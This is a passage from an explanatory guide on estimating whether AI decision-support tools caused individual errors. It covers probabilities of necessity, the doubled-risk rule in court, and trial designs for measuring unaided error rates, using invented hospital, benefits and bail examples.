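Sometimes the choice of comparison matters little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles, which have modern safety aids. When several reasonable comparisons give similar results, an investigator does not need to decide which is best.

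A perfect match is rare, so the investigator should list the remaining differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, similarly requires developers who compare a model with people to describe those people's skills and testing conditions. Developers should also report any important differences from the model's test, such as grading people only on questions in their own field.

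### When only the threshold has changed

The balance of false alarms against misses deserves its own check, because people can reduce one by accepting more of the other. Suppose doctors sort 1,000 patients by how likely a clot seems, without any software:

| Doctor's impression | Patients | Patients with a clot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | 100 | 60 |
| Possible | 300 | 30 |
| Unlikely | 600 | 10 |

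If the doctors scan only the "likely" group, they miss 40 of the 100 clots and scan 40 people who don't have one. If they scan the "possible" group as well, they miss only 10 clots but scan 310 people who don't have one. Scanning both groups lowers the threshold for ordering a scan, but doesn't make the doctors any better at telling which patients have clots.

Suppose this shift happened in the month the hospital installed its software. An investigator who counted only missed clots would credit the software with cutting errors by three-quarters, even though the total number of wrong decisions had quadrupled, from 80 to 320. The software may have caused the shift, for instance by displaying so many warnings that doctors became more cautious, but a memo telling doctors to scan more people could have done the same. To find out whether the software improved doctors' judgement, the investigator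 should compare the number of missed clots at the same number of unnecessary scans.

The software can also raise doctors' threshold for ordering a scan. If it did so here, it may be a but-for cause of the man's discharge even if it made them no worse at recognising clots.

### More decisions at a lower error rate

AI decision support often increases the number of decisions, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to people it suspects of fraud, and a decision is wrong if the person was honest. With a new AI tool, the office gets through ten times as many cases:

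| | Old process | New process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 3% |
| Wrong decisions per day | 5 | 30 |
| Right decisions per day | 95 | 970 |

The error rate falls by two-fifths, but the number of wrong decisions rises sixfold, to 30. At the old pace, the office would have dealt with only 100 of the day's 1,000 cases. If those 100 were a random selection, they would include about 3 of the 30 wrongly decided cases. The other 27 people would have kept their payments that day because nobody would have reached their cases. If the office could not have worked at the new pace without the tool, the tool is a but-for cause of those 27 errors, and an investigator can't rule it out just because it lowers the error rate. For the remaining 3, the investigator still has to ask whether staff would have made the same mistake unaided.

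An office would probably take the strongest suspicions first, so the investigator should find out where the person's case would have ranked. Staff would have reached a case ranked 40th anyway, but not one ranked 800th. If there was a backlog, staff might have reached the case a month later and made the same mistake, or new evidence might have cleared the person by then.

The argument works only when the harm comes from acting. If the tool reads scans that nobody would otherwise have read, a cancer it misses would have gone unnoticed anyway, but nobody would have ordered an unnecessary biopsy without the tool. Similarly, a strike on a target that slower planning would never have reached would not have happened without the tool. The pace of the 2026 campaign in Iran makes this possibility important.

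Formal measures of risk and blame can miss this effect. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate the expected loss per decision as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the severity of the harm. If the last two stay the same, the expected loss per decision is 40% lower under the benefits office's new process than under the old one. The investigator has to multiply by the number of decisions to get the daily loss, which is six times as high. The formula from Qi, Schölkopf and Jin gives a blame score of zero, since 3% is less than 5%. They also reduce blame when a process makes decisions more cheaply, but an investigator shouldn't use that discount when deciding causation, because cheap decisions may be the reason the office reached the person's case.

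The UK's Automated Vehicles Act addresses both the quality of the driving and the total harm. Its section on a *Statement of safety principles* (2024) sets the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". 39 Essex Chambers explain in *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that the principles must also aim to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would otherwise be. If automated vehicles replaced human drivers and crashed half as often per mile, but people travelled three times as far, there would be 50% more crashes. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles* consultation raises the possibility of a regulator also using these principles to decide whether to investigate an incident.

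None of this shows that the benefits office should abandon its tool, which also makes 970 correct decisions a day, compared with the 95 that staff used to make.

### Staffing cuts and time pressure

New software often arrives together with other changes. Suppose the invented hospital cut the number of emergency doctors when it installed its software, which is why they now have half as long with each patient. To separate the two effects, an investigator would need four rates of missed clots:

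| | Without the software | With the software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original staffing | 6% | 4% |
| Reduced staffing | 12% | 8% |

The software cuts misses by a third at either staffing level, and the staffing cut doubles them with or without the software. The hospital's records would probably contain only the 6% miss rate from before both changes and the 8% from after, and comparing those makes the software look harmful. Switching the software off for a month wouldn't reproduce the 6%, because the hospital would still have fewer staff and the remaining doctors may have become less skilled at working without it.

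Whether the staffing cut counts as part of the AI's effect depends on why it happened. If the hospital's board had approved the cut before anyone proposed the software, the comparison process should have the smaller staff, and the software looks beneficial. If the hospital cut staff to pay for the software, or because the vendor promised that fewer doctors could handle the same number of patients, the cut is part of the effect of adopting the software, and the comparison process should have the original staff. Board minutes, budgets and sales documents can help establish whether the cut or the software proposal came first.

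Time pressure is part of the tool when the software sets the pace, for instance by loading the next case automatically or removing an alert after 30 seconds. If a manager raised the target to five patients an hour because the software seemed to make that possible, the target is a separate management cause. The software may still be a but-for cause of the target, and investigators can name both in the finding. They should also report the effects of each separately, because the remedies differ. Withdrawing the software would raise misses from 8% to 12%, while keeping it and restoring the staff would cut them to 4%.

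### A specification to complete first

The investigator should write down the comparison, and date it, before seeing any error rates. Someone who has already seen them may choose the comparison that gives the answer they expected. If the parties disagree about the right comparison, the specification can include a second one, with a commitment to report both results. For the man with the clot, it might look like this:

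| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Suspected cause | The software's "low" rating |
| Error | Sending home a patient with a clot without ordering a scan |
| Main comparison process | The same doctors on the same shift, with no rating |
| Evidence that this would have happened | The hospital's plan for outages, which tells doctors to carry on without the software |
| Starting point | The moment the doctor opens the man's record |
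| Cases to count | Adults in the same department with chest pain or breathlessness and a clot that a scan confirms within 30 days |
| Information, time and skill | The same notes and tests, 12 minutes per patient, emergency doctors with similar experience |
| Severity | Every missed clot, with deaths and permanent injuries also counted separately |
| Opposite error to report | Scans of patients who have no clot |
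| Cases the comparison process would not have reached | None, because doctors see every patient either way |
| Changes that came with the tool | A staffing cut that the hospital made to pay for the software |
| Second comparison | The department with its original staff and no software |
| Known differences that remain | Doctors may have become less practised at working without the rating |

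## Calculating how likely it is that the AI made the difference

Once the investigator has chosen a comparison process and found its error rate, the next step is to calculate the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a person who erred with the AI would not have erred without it. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines this probability for any cause and effect, and courts use much the same idea when they ask whether a drug made someone ill. The error rates with and without the AI usually give only a range for the probability, and the range is often wide.

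### From two error rates to a range

Let p1 be the assisted error rate and p0 the unaided rate under the chosen comparison process. Suppose, with new numbers, that 1,000 patients with a clot come to the invented hospital. Doctors would miss 40 of the clots without the software (p0 = 4%) and 60 with it (p1 = 6%).

The man who was sent home is one of the 60. Some of those 60 clots are new errors, meaning that doctors would have caught them without the software. Call the number of new errors n. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, fill in a table of this kind for a trial of aspirin. For the clots it looks like this:

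| | Caught without the software | Missed without the software | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed with the software | n | 60 − n | 60 |
| Caught with the software | 960 − n | n − 20 | 940 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The two error rates give the totals but not n, because each patient goes through the department only once, with the software or without it. No cell can be negative, so n must be at least 20 (from the n − 20 cell) and at most 60 (from the 60 − n cell). The probability of necessity is n/60, so it lies between one-third and 1.

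The same steps work for any pair of rates:

max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

New errors must account for at least the increase in errors, which sets the lower limit. They can come only from cases that people would get right unaided, which sets the upper limit. The upper limit falls below 1 only when the two error rates add up to more than 100%, which is unusual across a whole department but can happen with a single difficult file. In the invented panel review, 7 of 20 doctors would have sent the man home without seeing the rating, and 14 of 20 would have done so after seeing it. If those were the true rates, the range would run from 50% to 93%. Choosing 65%, the share of doctors who got it right unaided, would assume that a doctor's decision with the rating is unrelated to the decision she would have made without it.

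### A tool that reduces errors

Now suppose the software is a good one, and doctors who use it miss 30 clots instead of 40. The formula then gives a range from 0 to 1. Both extremes fit the same two error rates:

| | Errors prevented | Old errors that remain | New errors | Misses with the software | Probability of necessity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 are old errors | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
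| All 30 are new errors | 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1 |

The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the rates don't show where. A vendor can therefore prove that its software reduces errors overall without ruling out that the software made a difference to this patient.

In Lehner and Yeo's illustrative cancer figures, the AI reduces clinicians' false alarms from 180 to 160 per 1,000 patients. But 70 of those 160 would not have happened without the AI, so the probability of necessity for a false alarm is 44%.

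### What the assumptions do

The range is valid only if there is no confounding, meaning that the unaided rate is the rate the assisted cases would have had without the software. This assumption is reasonable in a randomised trial, but much less so when doctors choose whether to open the rating. Dawid and colleagues point out that an onlooker who sees someone take an aspirin can infer that her headache is probably bad. Similarly, a doctor may open the rating because the case puzzles her, and puzzling cases go wrong more often anyway.

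If we assume monotonicity, meaning that the AI never prevents an error the person would otherwise have made, the range shrinks to a single figure. In the first example, this makes the n − 20 cell zero, so n is 20 and the probability of necessity is exactly 20/60, or one-third. This is the excess fraction, (p1 − p0)/p1. Without monotonicity, the excess fraction is only the lower limit of the probability of necessity.

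Epidemiologists call the monotonicity assumption "no prevention". It is more plausible for a poison than for decision support, which hospitals buy to prevent errors. It can't be true in the second example, because misses fell from 40 to 30, so the software must have prevented at least 10 of them. When the assisted rate is higher than the unaided one, the assumption could be true, but the investigator needs a reason to believe it.

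The design of some software supplies such a reason. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study systems that give users a shortlist of answers they must choose from. They assume that removing wrong answers from the list never causes a person who would have succeeded to fail. Under this assumption, new errors arise only when the person would have been right unaided and the shortlist leaves out the right answer. Researchers can count those cases by comparing people's unaided decisions with the software's shortlists, without anyone using the software.

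No experiment can confirm that assumption, because it concerns what the same person would have done on the same occasion. Straitouri and colleagues also consider a weaker version, in which shortening the list helps people on average. Researchers can test this version, but it gives only a range. Software that only recommends an answer doesn't restrict the user, so neither version applies to it directly.

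### Adding records of ordinary use

An investigator may be able to correct for confounding by combining an experiment with records of ordinary use. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a man who died after taking a drug. The manufacturer cites a trial with 16 deaths per 1,000 patients on the drug and 14 per 1,000 off it, an excess fraction of 12.5%. The man's side produces records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, with 2 deaths among 1,000 who took it and 28 among 1,000 who didn't.

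These records seem to favour the drug, but together with the trial they show that it killed both users. According to the trial, if none of the 2,000 patients had taken the drug, 28 of them would have died. The 1,000 patients who avoided it already account for 28 deaths, so no users would have died without it. The probability of necessity is 100%, setting aside sampling error. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but the method is general:

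lowest possible probability of necessity = (errors in ordinary use − errors expected if nobody used the AI) / errors made with the AI

Suppose an experiment at the invented hospital shows that doctors miss 40 clots per 1,000 when none of them can see the rating. In ordinary use, they open the rating for 500 of 1,000 patients and miss 30 clots in that group, or 6%. The result then depends on how many clots they miss in the other 500 patients:

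| | Doctors open the rating in easier cases | Doctors open it in harder cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses when they don't open it | 25 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
| Misses expected in the other 500 without the software | 40 − 25 = 15 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| New errors among the 30 actual misses | At least 15 (50%) | At least 0 |
| Excess fraction from the records alone | 17% | 67% |

Using the records alone would understate the software's effect in the first column and could greatly overstate it in the second. If monotonicity holds, the minimum in each column is the exact answer. The method works only if the experiment and the records cover the same kind of patients.

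In *Probabilities of Causation*, Li and Pearl (2022) calculate how much such records can be expected to help. They look at a related quantity, the share of all cases in which the outcome depends on the cause. In a simulated example, a trial alone shows that a vaccine would make the difference for between 5% and 52% of people, and adding records of people's own choices narrows this to between 33% and 41%. The expected gain is largest when both rates are near 50% and small when they are near 0 or 100%. Most error rates are low, so the gain is usually small, but it can still matter when the investigator divides it by a small number of errors.

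### Deciding the same cases both ways

A paired study, in which people decide the same cases both with and without the AI, gives a more direct estimate because it shows which errors occur only with the AI. Suppose doctors decide all 1,000 cases both ways. They miss 30 clots with the software and 40 without it, and 22 of the clots are missed both times. The software prevented 18 misses and introduced 8, so the estimated probability of necessity is 8/30, or 27%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 30 misses, but its 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 44% is still far more informative than the range of 0% to 100% that the two error rates alone would allow.

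People are inconsistent, however, and in a paired study this can look like an effect of the software. Suppose the "software" is a blank screen. Doctors decide the same 1,000 cases once with it and once without, and they miss 40 clots each time, but only 30 of the clots are missed both times. A careless analyst would blame the blank screen for the other 10 misses in the round that used it, which are a quarter of that round's errors.

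Researchers can check for this by having doctors decide some cases twice without the software. If a quarter of errors disappear between two unaided rounds, then about 7 or 8 of the 30 assisted errors would probably disappear in an unaided round even if the software had no influence on them. Finding that 8 disappeared would then be very weak evidence that the software introduced any errors.

The theory behind these calculations has the same difficulty. Tian and Pearl assume that whatever determines a person's response stays constant between the real situation and the imagined one. They consider this reasonable for a patient's genes, but less so in economic systems, where people face rapidly changing pressures. An emergency doctor on a busy shift seems closer to the economic case. If a ringing phone could have changed her decision, there may be no definite answer to what she would have done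 without the rating, only a probability.

### The doubled-risk rule

Courts have dealt with similar arithmetic since at least the 1980s, mostly in cases about drugs and toxic substances. Epidemiologists call p1/p0 the relative risk. When it exceeds 2, the excess fraction exceeds 50%, which matches the usual civil standard of proof, "more likely than not". Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes *Cook v. United States* (1982), about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court reasoned that if vaccinated people had more than twice the risk of unvaccinated people, there was "a greater than 50% chance" that a given case was due to the vaccine. Some national insurance schemes use a doubled risk to decide whether a cancer is work-related, according to *Methods to recognize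 work-related cancer in workplaces, the general population, and by experts in the clinic*.

The rule is most useful to an investigator as a limit on p0, which must be below half of p1. If doctors miss 60 clots per 1,000 with the software and would miss fewer than 30 without it, the software was probably a but-for cause of a given miss.

English judges have disagreed about the rule. Laleng and Feeny (2022), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, describe how Lady Justice Smith endorsed it in *Sienkiewicz*, saying that a claimant could prove causation by showing that the exposure had "at least doubled" the risk. They think she meant "more than doubled", since an exactly doubled risk gives only a 50% probability of causation. In the Supreme Court, Lord Rodger said that courts should not follow her guidance, but the other judges' views differed, and the argument has continued. In *Mather v Ministry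 of Defence* (2021), the defendant argued that a claim over multiple sclerosis had to fail unless the exposure had more than doubled the claimant's risk.

That argument reverses the rule, and the reverse is false. Dawid and colleagues explain that a relative risk above 2 puts the probability above 50% if there is no confounding, but a relative risk below 2 does not put it below 50%. Laleng and Feeny use the example of a woman who develops a clot in her leg after a long flight. Her insurer refuses to pay because her policy excludes clots caused by long flights. One review found a relative risk of 1.7 for clots after long flights, so the probability that the flight caused hers is at least 41%, but it could be much higher. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, also stresses that the calculation gives only a lower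 limit.

When errors are rare, a comparison of error rates with and without the software can show that it probably made the difference, but can't realistically show that it probably didn't. To show that from the two rates alone, an investigator would need the upper limit, (1 − p0)/p1, to be below 50%. If doctors miss 6% of clots with the software, they would have to miss more than 97% without it. Showing that the software probably made no difference therefore takes a paired study, a good argument for monotonicity or evidence from the case itself, such as a diagnosis the doctor wrote down before she saw the rating.

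### Greenland's objection

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland criticizes the doubled-risk rule in more detail in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999). He writes that experts commonly equate the excess fraction with the probability of causation without qualification, and that this error has entered judicial precedents and legislation. It is an error partly because an exposure can prevent some cases while causing others, as the software does when it cuts misses from 40 to 30, and partly because an exposure can bring forward a harm that would have happened anyway.

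Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, give the example of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, 6 of them in the last five years. If the radiation made every case appear five years early, only the last 6 would otherwise have appeared after the 20 years. The excess fraction is therefore 6/24, or 25%, even though the radiation contributed to all 24 cases. The excess fraction would also be 25% if the radiation had caused 6 cases and had no effect on the other 18. An investigator could not tell these two situations apart, even with a perfect comparison group.

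Something similar can happen with decision support. Suppose wrong "low" ratings cause some very ill patients to die in March who would otherwise have died in October. A count of deaths at the end of the year would show no excess. An investigator can reduce this problem by recording when each harm happened and how severe it was, not only whether it happened before a cut-off date.

Timing can also separate a but-for cause from a contributing factor. Greenland and Robins imagine a soldier who dies from a machine-gun bullet ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet killed him, even if the shell would have killed him moments later. Similarly, a doctor might rely on a "low" rating when, without it, she would have relied on a misleading note from the nurse and sent the man home anyway. The rating would not be a but-for cause of the discharge, but an investigator could reasonably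 call it a contributing factor, even if the excess fraction is zero, because the doctor actually relied on it.

Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, replies that Greenland's objections may be true but that the burden of proof stays on whoever claims causation. It adds that if there is serious evidence that the risk is concentrated in a subgroup, researchers can study that subgroup and use the relative risk found there. The reply has some force in court, where one side has to lose even if the evidence is inconclusive. An investigator doesn't have to decide for either side and can report the excess fraction as a minimum.

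### From a thousand cases to one

A hospital deciding whether to buy the software can compare 6% with 4% and stop there. An investigator has a harder task, because the miss has already happened and the question is whether the software caused it. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2018), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, set out three conditions for applying group rates to one person. Adapted to decision support, they are:

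- Among cases that share the known details, the study compares assisted and unaided decisions fairly.
- The investigator knows enough about the case that the doctor's use of the software gives no further hint about how difficult it was.
- Given those details, the case is comparable with the cases in the study.

Dawid and colleagues warn that these conditions hold only in special circumstances and need detailed justification. They cite a study of over a million diabetic patients that put the relative risk of hospitalisation for heart-valve disease at 3.1 for those who took the drug benfluorex, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 4.0. If all three conditions held, the probability of causation would be at least 68%, but because of sampling error that lower limit could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 75%.

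The conditions leave open which details to use. This is the reference class problem, and *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024), which draws on earlier work by Dawid, concludes that there is no conclusive basis for solving it. The choice can make a big difference. Suppose the hospital divides its 1,000 clot patients by symptoms:

| | Patients | Missed without the software | Missed with the software | Lowest possible probability of necessity |
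| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical symptoms | 800 | 16 | 12 | 0% |
| Vague symptoms | 200 | 24 | 48 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 33% |

If the man's symptoms were vague, the lowest possible figure rises from 33% to 50%. Dividing the patients also raises the minimum for the whole group to 40%. At least 24 of the 60 misses must be new errors, because the software's benefits for typical patients no longer hide some of the harm it does to the rest. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) develops a general method for narrowing the range with such details. The method works even if the data come as separate breakdowns, for example by symptoms and by age but not by both together.

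However, narrower groups contain fewer cases, and an investigator who tries enough of them can find support for almost any answer. The written specification should therefore also state which details are used to define the group.

Usually the most important detail is that the software was wrong. An overall error rate includes all the cases in which it was right, which are of little relevance to a man whose rating was wrong. Take the good software again, the one that cuts misses from 40 to 30, and divide the patients by its output:

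| | Patients | Missed without the software | Missed with the software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software wrongly rates the risk as low | 50 | 12 | 20 |
| The software correctly rates it as high | 950 | 28 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 30 |

Among the patients with a wrong rating, doctors miss 20 clots with the software and 12 without it, so the probability of necessity is at least 8/20, or 40%. Monotonicity is much easier to believe in this group, since a falsely reassuring rating will seldom prevent a doctor from missing a clot. If it never does, the probability is exactly 40%, whereas the overall rates for the same software gave a range from 0 to 1. These numbers agree with the paired study, in which the 8 new errors were 27% of all 30 misses. The figure for this man is higher because it excludes the other 10 misses, which happened despite a correct rating.

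To get such a table, someone has to run the software on patients whose doctors can't see its output. Cusacovich and colleagues did this in simulated consultations, and their results give an excess fraction of about 29%, although sampling error alone makes any value from zero to about 50% plausible.

Sometimes the investigator isn't sure the doctor read the rating. Dawid and colleagues handle this by multiplying the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure took place. If the log and interviews suggest an 80% chance that she read the rating, the 40% probability of causation becomes 32%.

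These percentages can add up to more than 100%, because one incident can have several causes. They are therefore not shares of the blame. Dawid and colleagues give the example of a smoker who also lived beside a polluted road and developed lung cancer. Smoking and pollution can both be causes of the same cancer, just as a misleading rating and a staffing cut can both be causes of the same incident.

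### When nobody knows the unaided rate

Often the hospital can work out how many clots its doctors miss with the software, but nobody has measured how many they would miss without it. The investigator can then calculate the answer for every plausible unaided rate. If doctors miss 60 clots per 1,000 with the software, and there is no confounding, the results are:

| Clots missed per 1,000 without the software | Lowest possible probability of necessity |
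| --- | --- |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 60 or more | 0% |

On a graph, this is a straight line that falls from 100% when p0 is zero to 0% when p0 equals p1. If monotonicity is plausible, the line shows the probability for any p0 up to 60. Otherwise, the probability could be anywhere between the line and 100%.

The break-even value of p0 is 30. If an investigator needs the probability that the AI made the difference to be at least q, p0 must be no higher than (1 − q) × p1. For a probability of at least 75%, for example, p0 would have to be 15 or lower.

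The investigator doesn't need an exact unaided rate, only credible evidence of whether it is above or below 30 per 1,000. If three studies of similar departments found that unaided doctors miss 12, 18 and 25 clots per 1,000, the rates differ about twofold, but all of them support the finding that the software probably made the difference. If the studies found 45, 60 and 80, the rates would not support that finding, but they would count against it only if monotonicity was plausible. If two studies found 20 and 45, the evidence would be split, and the investigator should say so instead of averaging the rates.

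The assisted rate is usually uncertain too. If it is between 50 and 70, the break-even value is between 25 and 35, and an investigator who wants to be cautious about blaming the software should use 25. When neither rate is known locally, a relative risk from a good study elsewhere may be enough, because the lower limit depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

Weak evidence can still settle the matter if the investigator knows which way it is biased. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overestimate their own and their colleagues' accuracy without AI, and so to underestimate p0. If the hospital's senior doctors guess that they would miss 20 clots per 1,000, the true figure could easily be above 30, so their guess is poor evidence against the software. But if they guess 50, the true figure is probably at least that high, so the investigator can be fairly confident that it is above the break-even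 value.

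## Measuring how often people err without the tool

An investigator who has worked out the break-even value (30 missed clots per 1,000 in the last example) knows how good the evidence on the unaided rate needs to be. Researchers can estimate that rate in at least eight ways. The best are experiments that a hospital has to set up before an incident, so an investigator often has to use a weaker method.

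### Withholding the output at random

In the strongest design, a computer hides the software's rating from the doctor for a random half of patients and changes nothing else. Because the split is random, both halves have about the same mix of easy and hard cases. The doctors' error rate in the half without ratings is a fair estimate of the unaided rate for the same doctors on the same shifts. This experiment can't measure the error rate of the department with its original staff, if that is the right comparison.

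The main cost is the number of cases. To tell an unaided rate p0 from an assisted rate p1, each group needs roughly this many:

7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,860 |
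| 0.4% and 0.6% | 19,500 |
| 1 and 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

In the invented hospital, the 1,860 cases needed per group are patients with clots. If one in ten patients with chest pain or breathlessness has a clot, telling a 4% error rate from a 6% one takes 18,600 patients per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which would raise the number of clots needed per group from 1,860 to about 3,150. Hardly any organisation could run the trial for errors as rare as 1 in 10,000.

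The design usually fails because the two groups don't stay separate. Kelly and colleagues list threats including people in the control group who use AI anyway, effects that spread within a team, and software updates in the middle of a study. If doctors in the unaided group see the rating in a quarter of cases, perhaps on a colleague's screen, true error rates of 4% without the tool and 6% with it will be measured as 4.5% and 6%. The excess fraction then drops from 33% to 25%.

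Assigning doctors rather than individual patients to each group reduces this mixing. But the trial then needs more cases, because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other. With 50 clots per doctor and a correlation of only 0.02 between the same doctor's results, it needs about twice as many.

### The bail experiment

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, took part in an experiment of this kind. When an arrested person first appears in court, the judge either releases them without a deposit or demands cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of release or cash bail.

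Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. In each case, the judge had a 50% chance of being randomly assigned to receive the AI recommendation. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who then committed a new crime, or demanded cash bail from someone who wouldn't have committed one if released.

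Judges who received the recommendation agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often, though they still went against it in about a quarter of cases. Neither the total error rate nor the rate of either kind of error changed significantly. The researchers describe these estimates as relatively precise, but an experiment with about 945 cases per group will fail to detect a rise in an error rate from 20% to 23% more than half the time.

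The algorithm never decided a case alone, but the researchers knew what it had recommended in every case, so they could estimate how it would have done. Cases where the judge and the algorithm both chose cash bail do not affect the comparison, because the two were right or wrong together. Where the judge released someone, later events showed whether release was a mistake. The outcome is unknown for people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge did not. Anywhere from none to all of them might have committed a crime if released, so the researchers calculated a range instead of a single figure.

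The algorithm alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did, with no clear difference in mistaken releases. Across both kinds of error, the judges were clearly better only if one unnecessary bail order counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one mistaken release. Llama 3, an old language model that the researchers gave the same information as the algorithm, was also harsher than the judges. These are interim results from around 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

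Although overall performance didn't improve, the algorithm may still have contributed to an error in any particular case, because it may have made some decisions better and others worse, with the effects roughly cancelling out.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge demands cash bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done if released without it. The decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem as a student advising a company that made small loans. The company knew whether people repaid the loans its officers had approved, but it couldn't tell how many of the applicants they had refused would have repaid.

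Random assignment solves part of the problem, as some invented numbers for bail show:

| Per 1,000 arrested people | Judge alone | Judge with the recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released, then committed a new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Released, no new crime | 550 | 520 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 340 |

Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. Judges alone released 550 of them and judges with the recommendation released 520, so the recommendation must have led judges to impose unnecessary cash bail on 30 more people. It also prevented 10 mistaken releases, so wrong decisions rose by 20 overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this method works in general, provided that the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision.

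The experiment still doesn't measure the total error rate with or without the recommendation. Judges deciding alone ordered cash bail for 300 people, and anywhere from none to all of those orders may have been unnecessary. The recommendation adds 30 unnecessary orders, so the total with it is between 30 and 330. The excess fraction for an unnecessary bail order is therefore between 9% (30/330) and 100% (30/30). Calculating that fraction requires dividing the difference between the two error rates by the assisted rate, and even a well-run experiment may supply only the difference.

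In the invented hospital, doctors don't see what happens to the patients they send home without a scan. If they find 960 clots without the rating and 940 with it, in random groups of equal size, the rating led to about 20 more missed clots. To learn how many they missed altogether, someone has to follow up the patients who went home. A phone call after 30 days would identify many of those who collapsed near a different hospital, but few of those whose clots dissolved unnoticed.

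### Recording the decision first

In a less demanding design, the doctor enters a provisional decision before the software shows its rating, so each patient has an unaided decision and a final one. If an entry takes 20 seconds and the department sees 150 patients a day, the entries take 50 minutes of doctors' time a day. Of the eight designs, only this one routinely records what the doctor in an incident thought about the patient before seeing the rating, so it could provide evidence about the incident itself as well as an error rate.

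The weakness is that doctors who know a rating is coming may click through the form without seriously considering their provisional decision. If they would miss 4% of clots when working alone, 6% with the software, and 7% in their hurried provisional entries, the software will appear to reduce errors when it actually increases them. To check for this, the hospital can withhold the rating for a few randomly chosen patients after the doctor has entered a provisional decision. If doctors then correct many of their own entries, those entries are a poor measure of unaided work.

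Having to answer before seeing its rating also changes how people use the software. A doctor who has already typed "discharge" may defend that answer, or filling in the form may make her think harder. The error rate for final answers therefore doesn't apply to a hospital where doctors see the rating first, even if the rate for provisional answers is sound.

### Running the tool silently

The hospital can instead run the software alongside normal work and hide its output from everyone who treats patients. This measures the error rates of the AI alone and of unaided doctors on the same cases, including the doctors' error rate among patients whom the software wrongly rates as low risk. Doctors do nothing extra, so most of the cost is in storing outputs and following up patients.

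Silent running doesn't measure the error rate of assisted decisions, so the hospital has to get that rate from later use, when other things may have changed. It is also awkward when the hidden software flags a clot that the doctor has missed. One solution is for someone outside the department to review serious alarms soon after the doctor's decision and call the patient back if necessary. The researchers still count the original decision as an error, even though the patient came to no harm.

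### Deciding the same cases twice

D'Amour points out that software can run again on old cases but a person can't. The nearest substitute is a paired study, in which half of the doctors read a set of files without the software and then, some weeks later, with it. The other half use the software first, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally.

A paired study needs far fewer cases because every doctor reads the same easy and hard files in both rounds. Suppose the error rate is 4% without the software, which introduces 25 errors per 1,000 files and prevents 5, raising the rate to 6%. To detect this increase, a paired study would need about 590 files, each read twice, while a randomised trial would need 3,720 patients with clots across its two groups.

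A paired study is less realistic than ordinary practice, because doctors may remember a striking file and they read all the files in a test session where nobody's health is at stake. It therefore measures how much the software changes decisions better than it measures how often doctors err on an ordinary shift. This may be enough to estimate an excess fraction, since the ratio of the two error rates may carry over to ordinary practice better than the rates themselves.

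### Comparing before and after

The cheapest design is to compare errors before and after the software was introduced, using records the hospital already has. Its typical flaw is that the effects of other changes, such as new staff, new guidelines or a bad winter for chest infections, are also counted as effects of the software.

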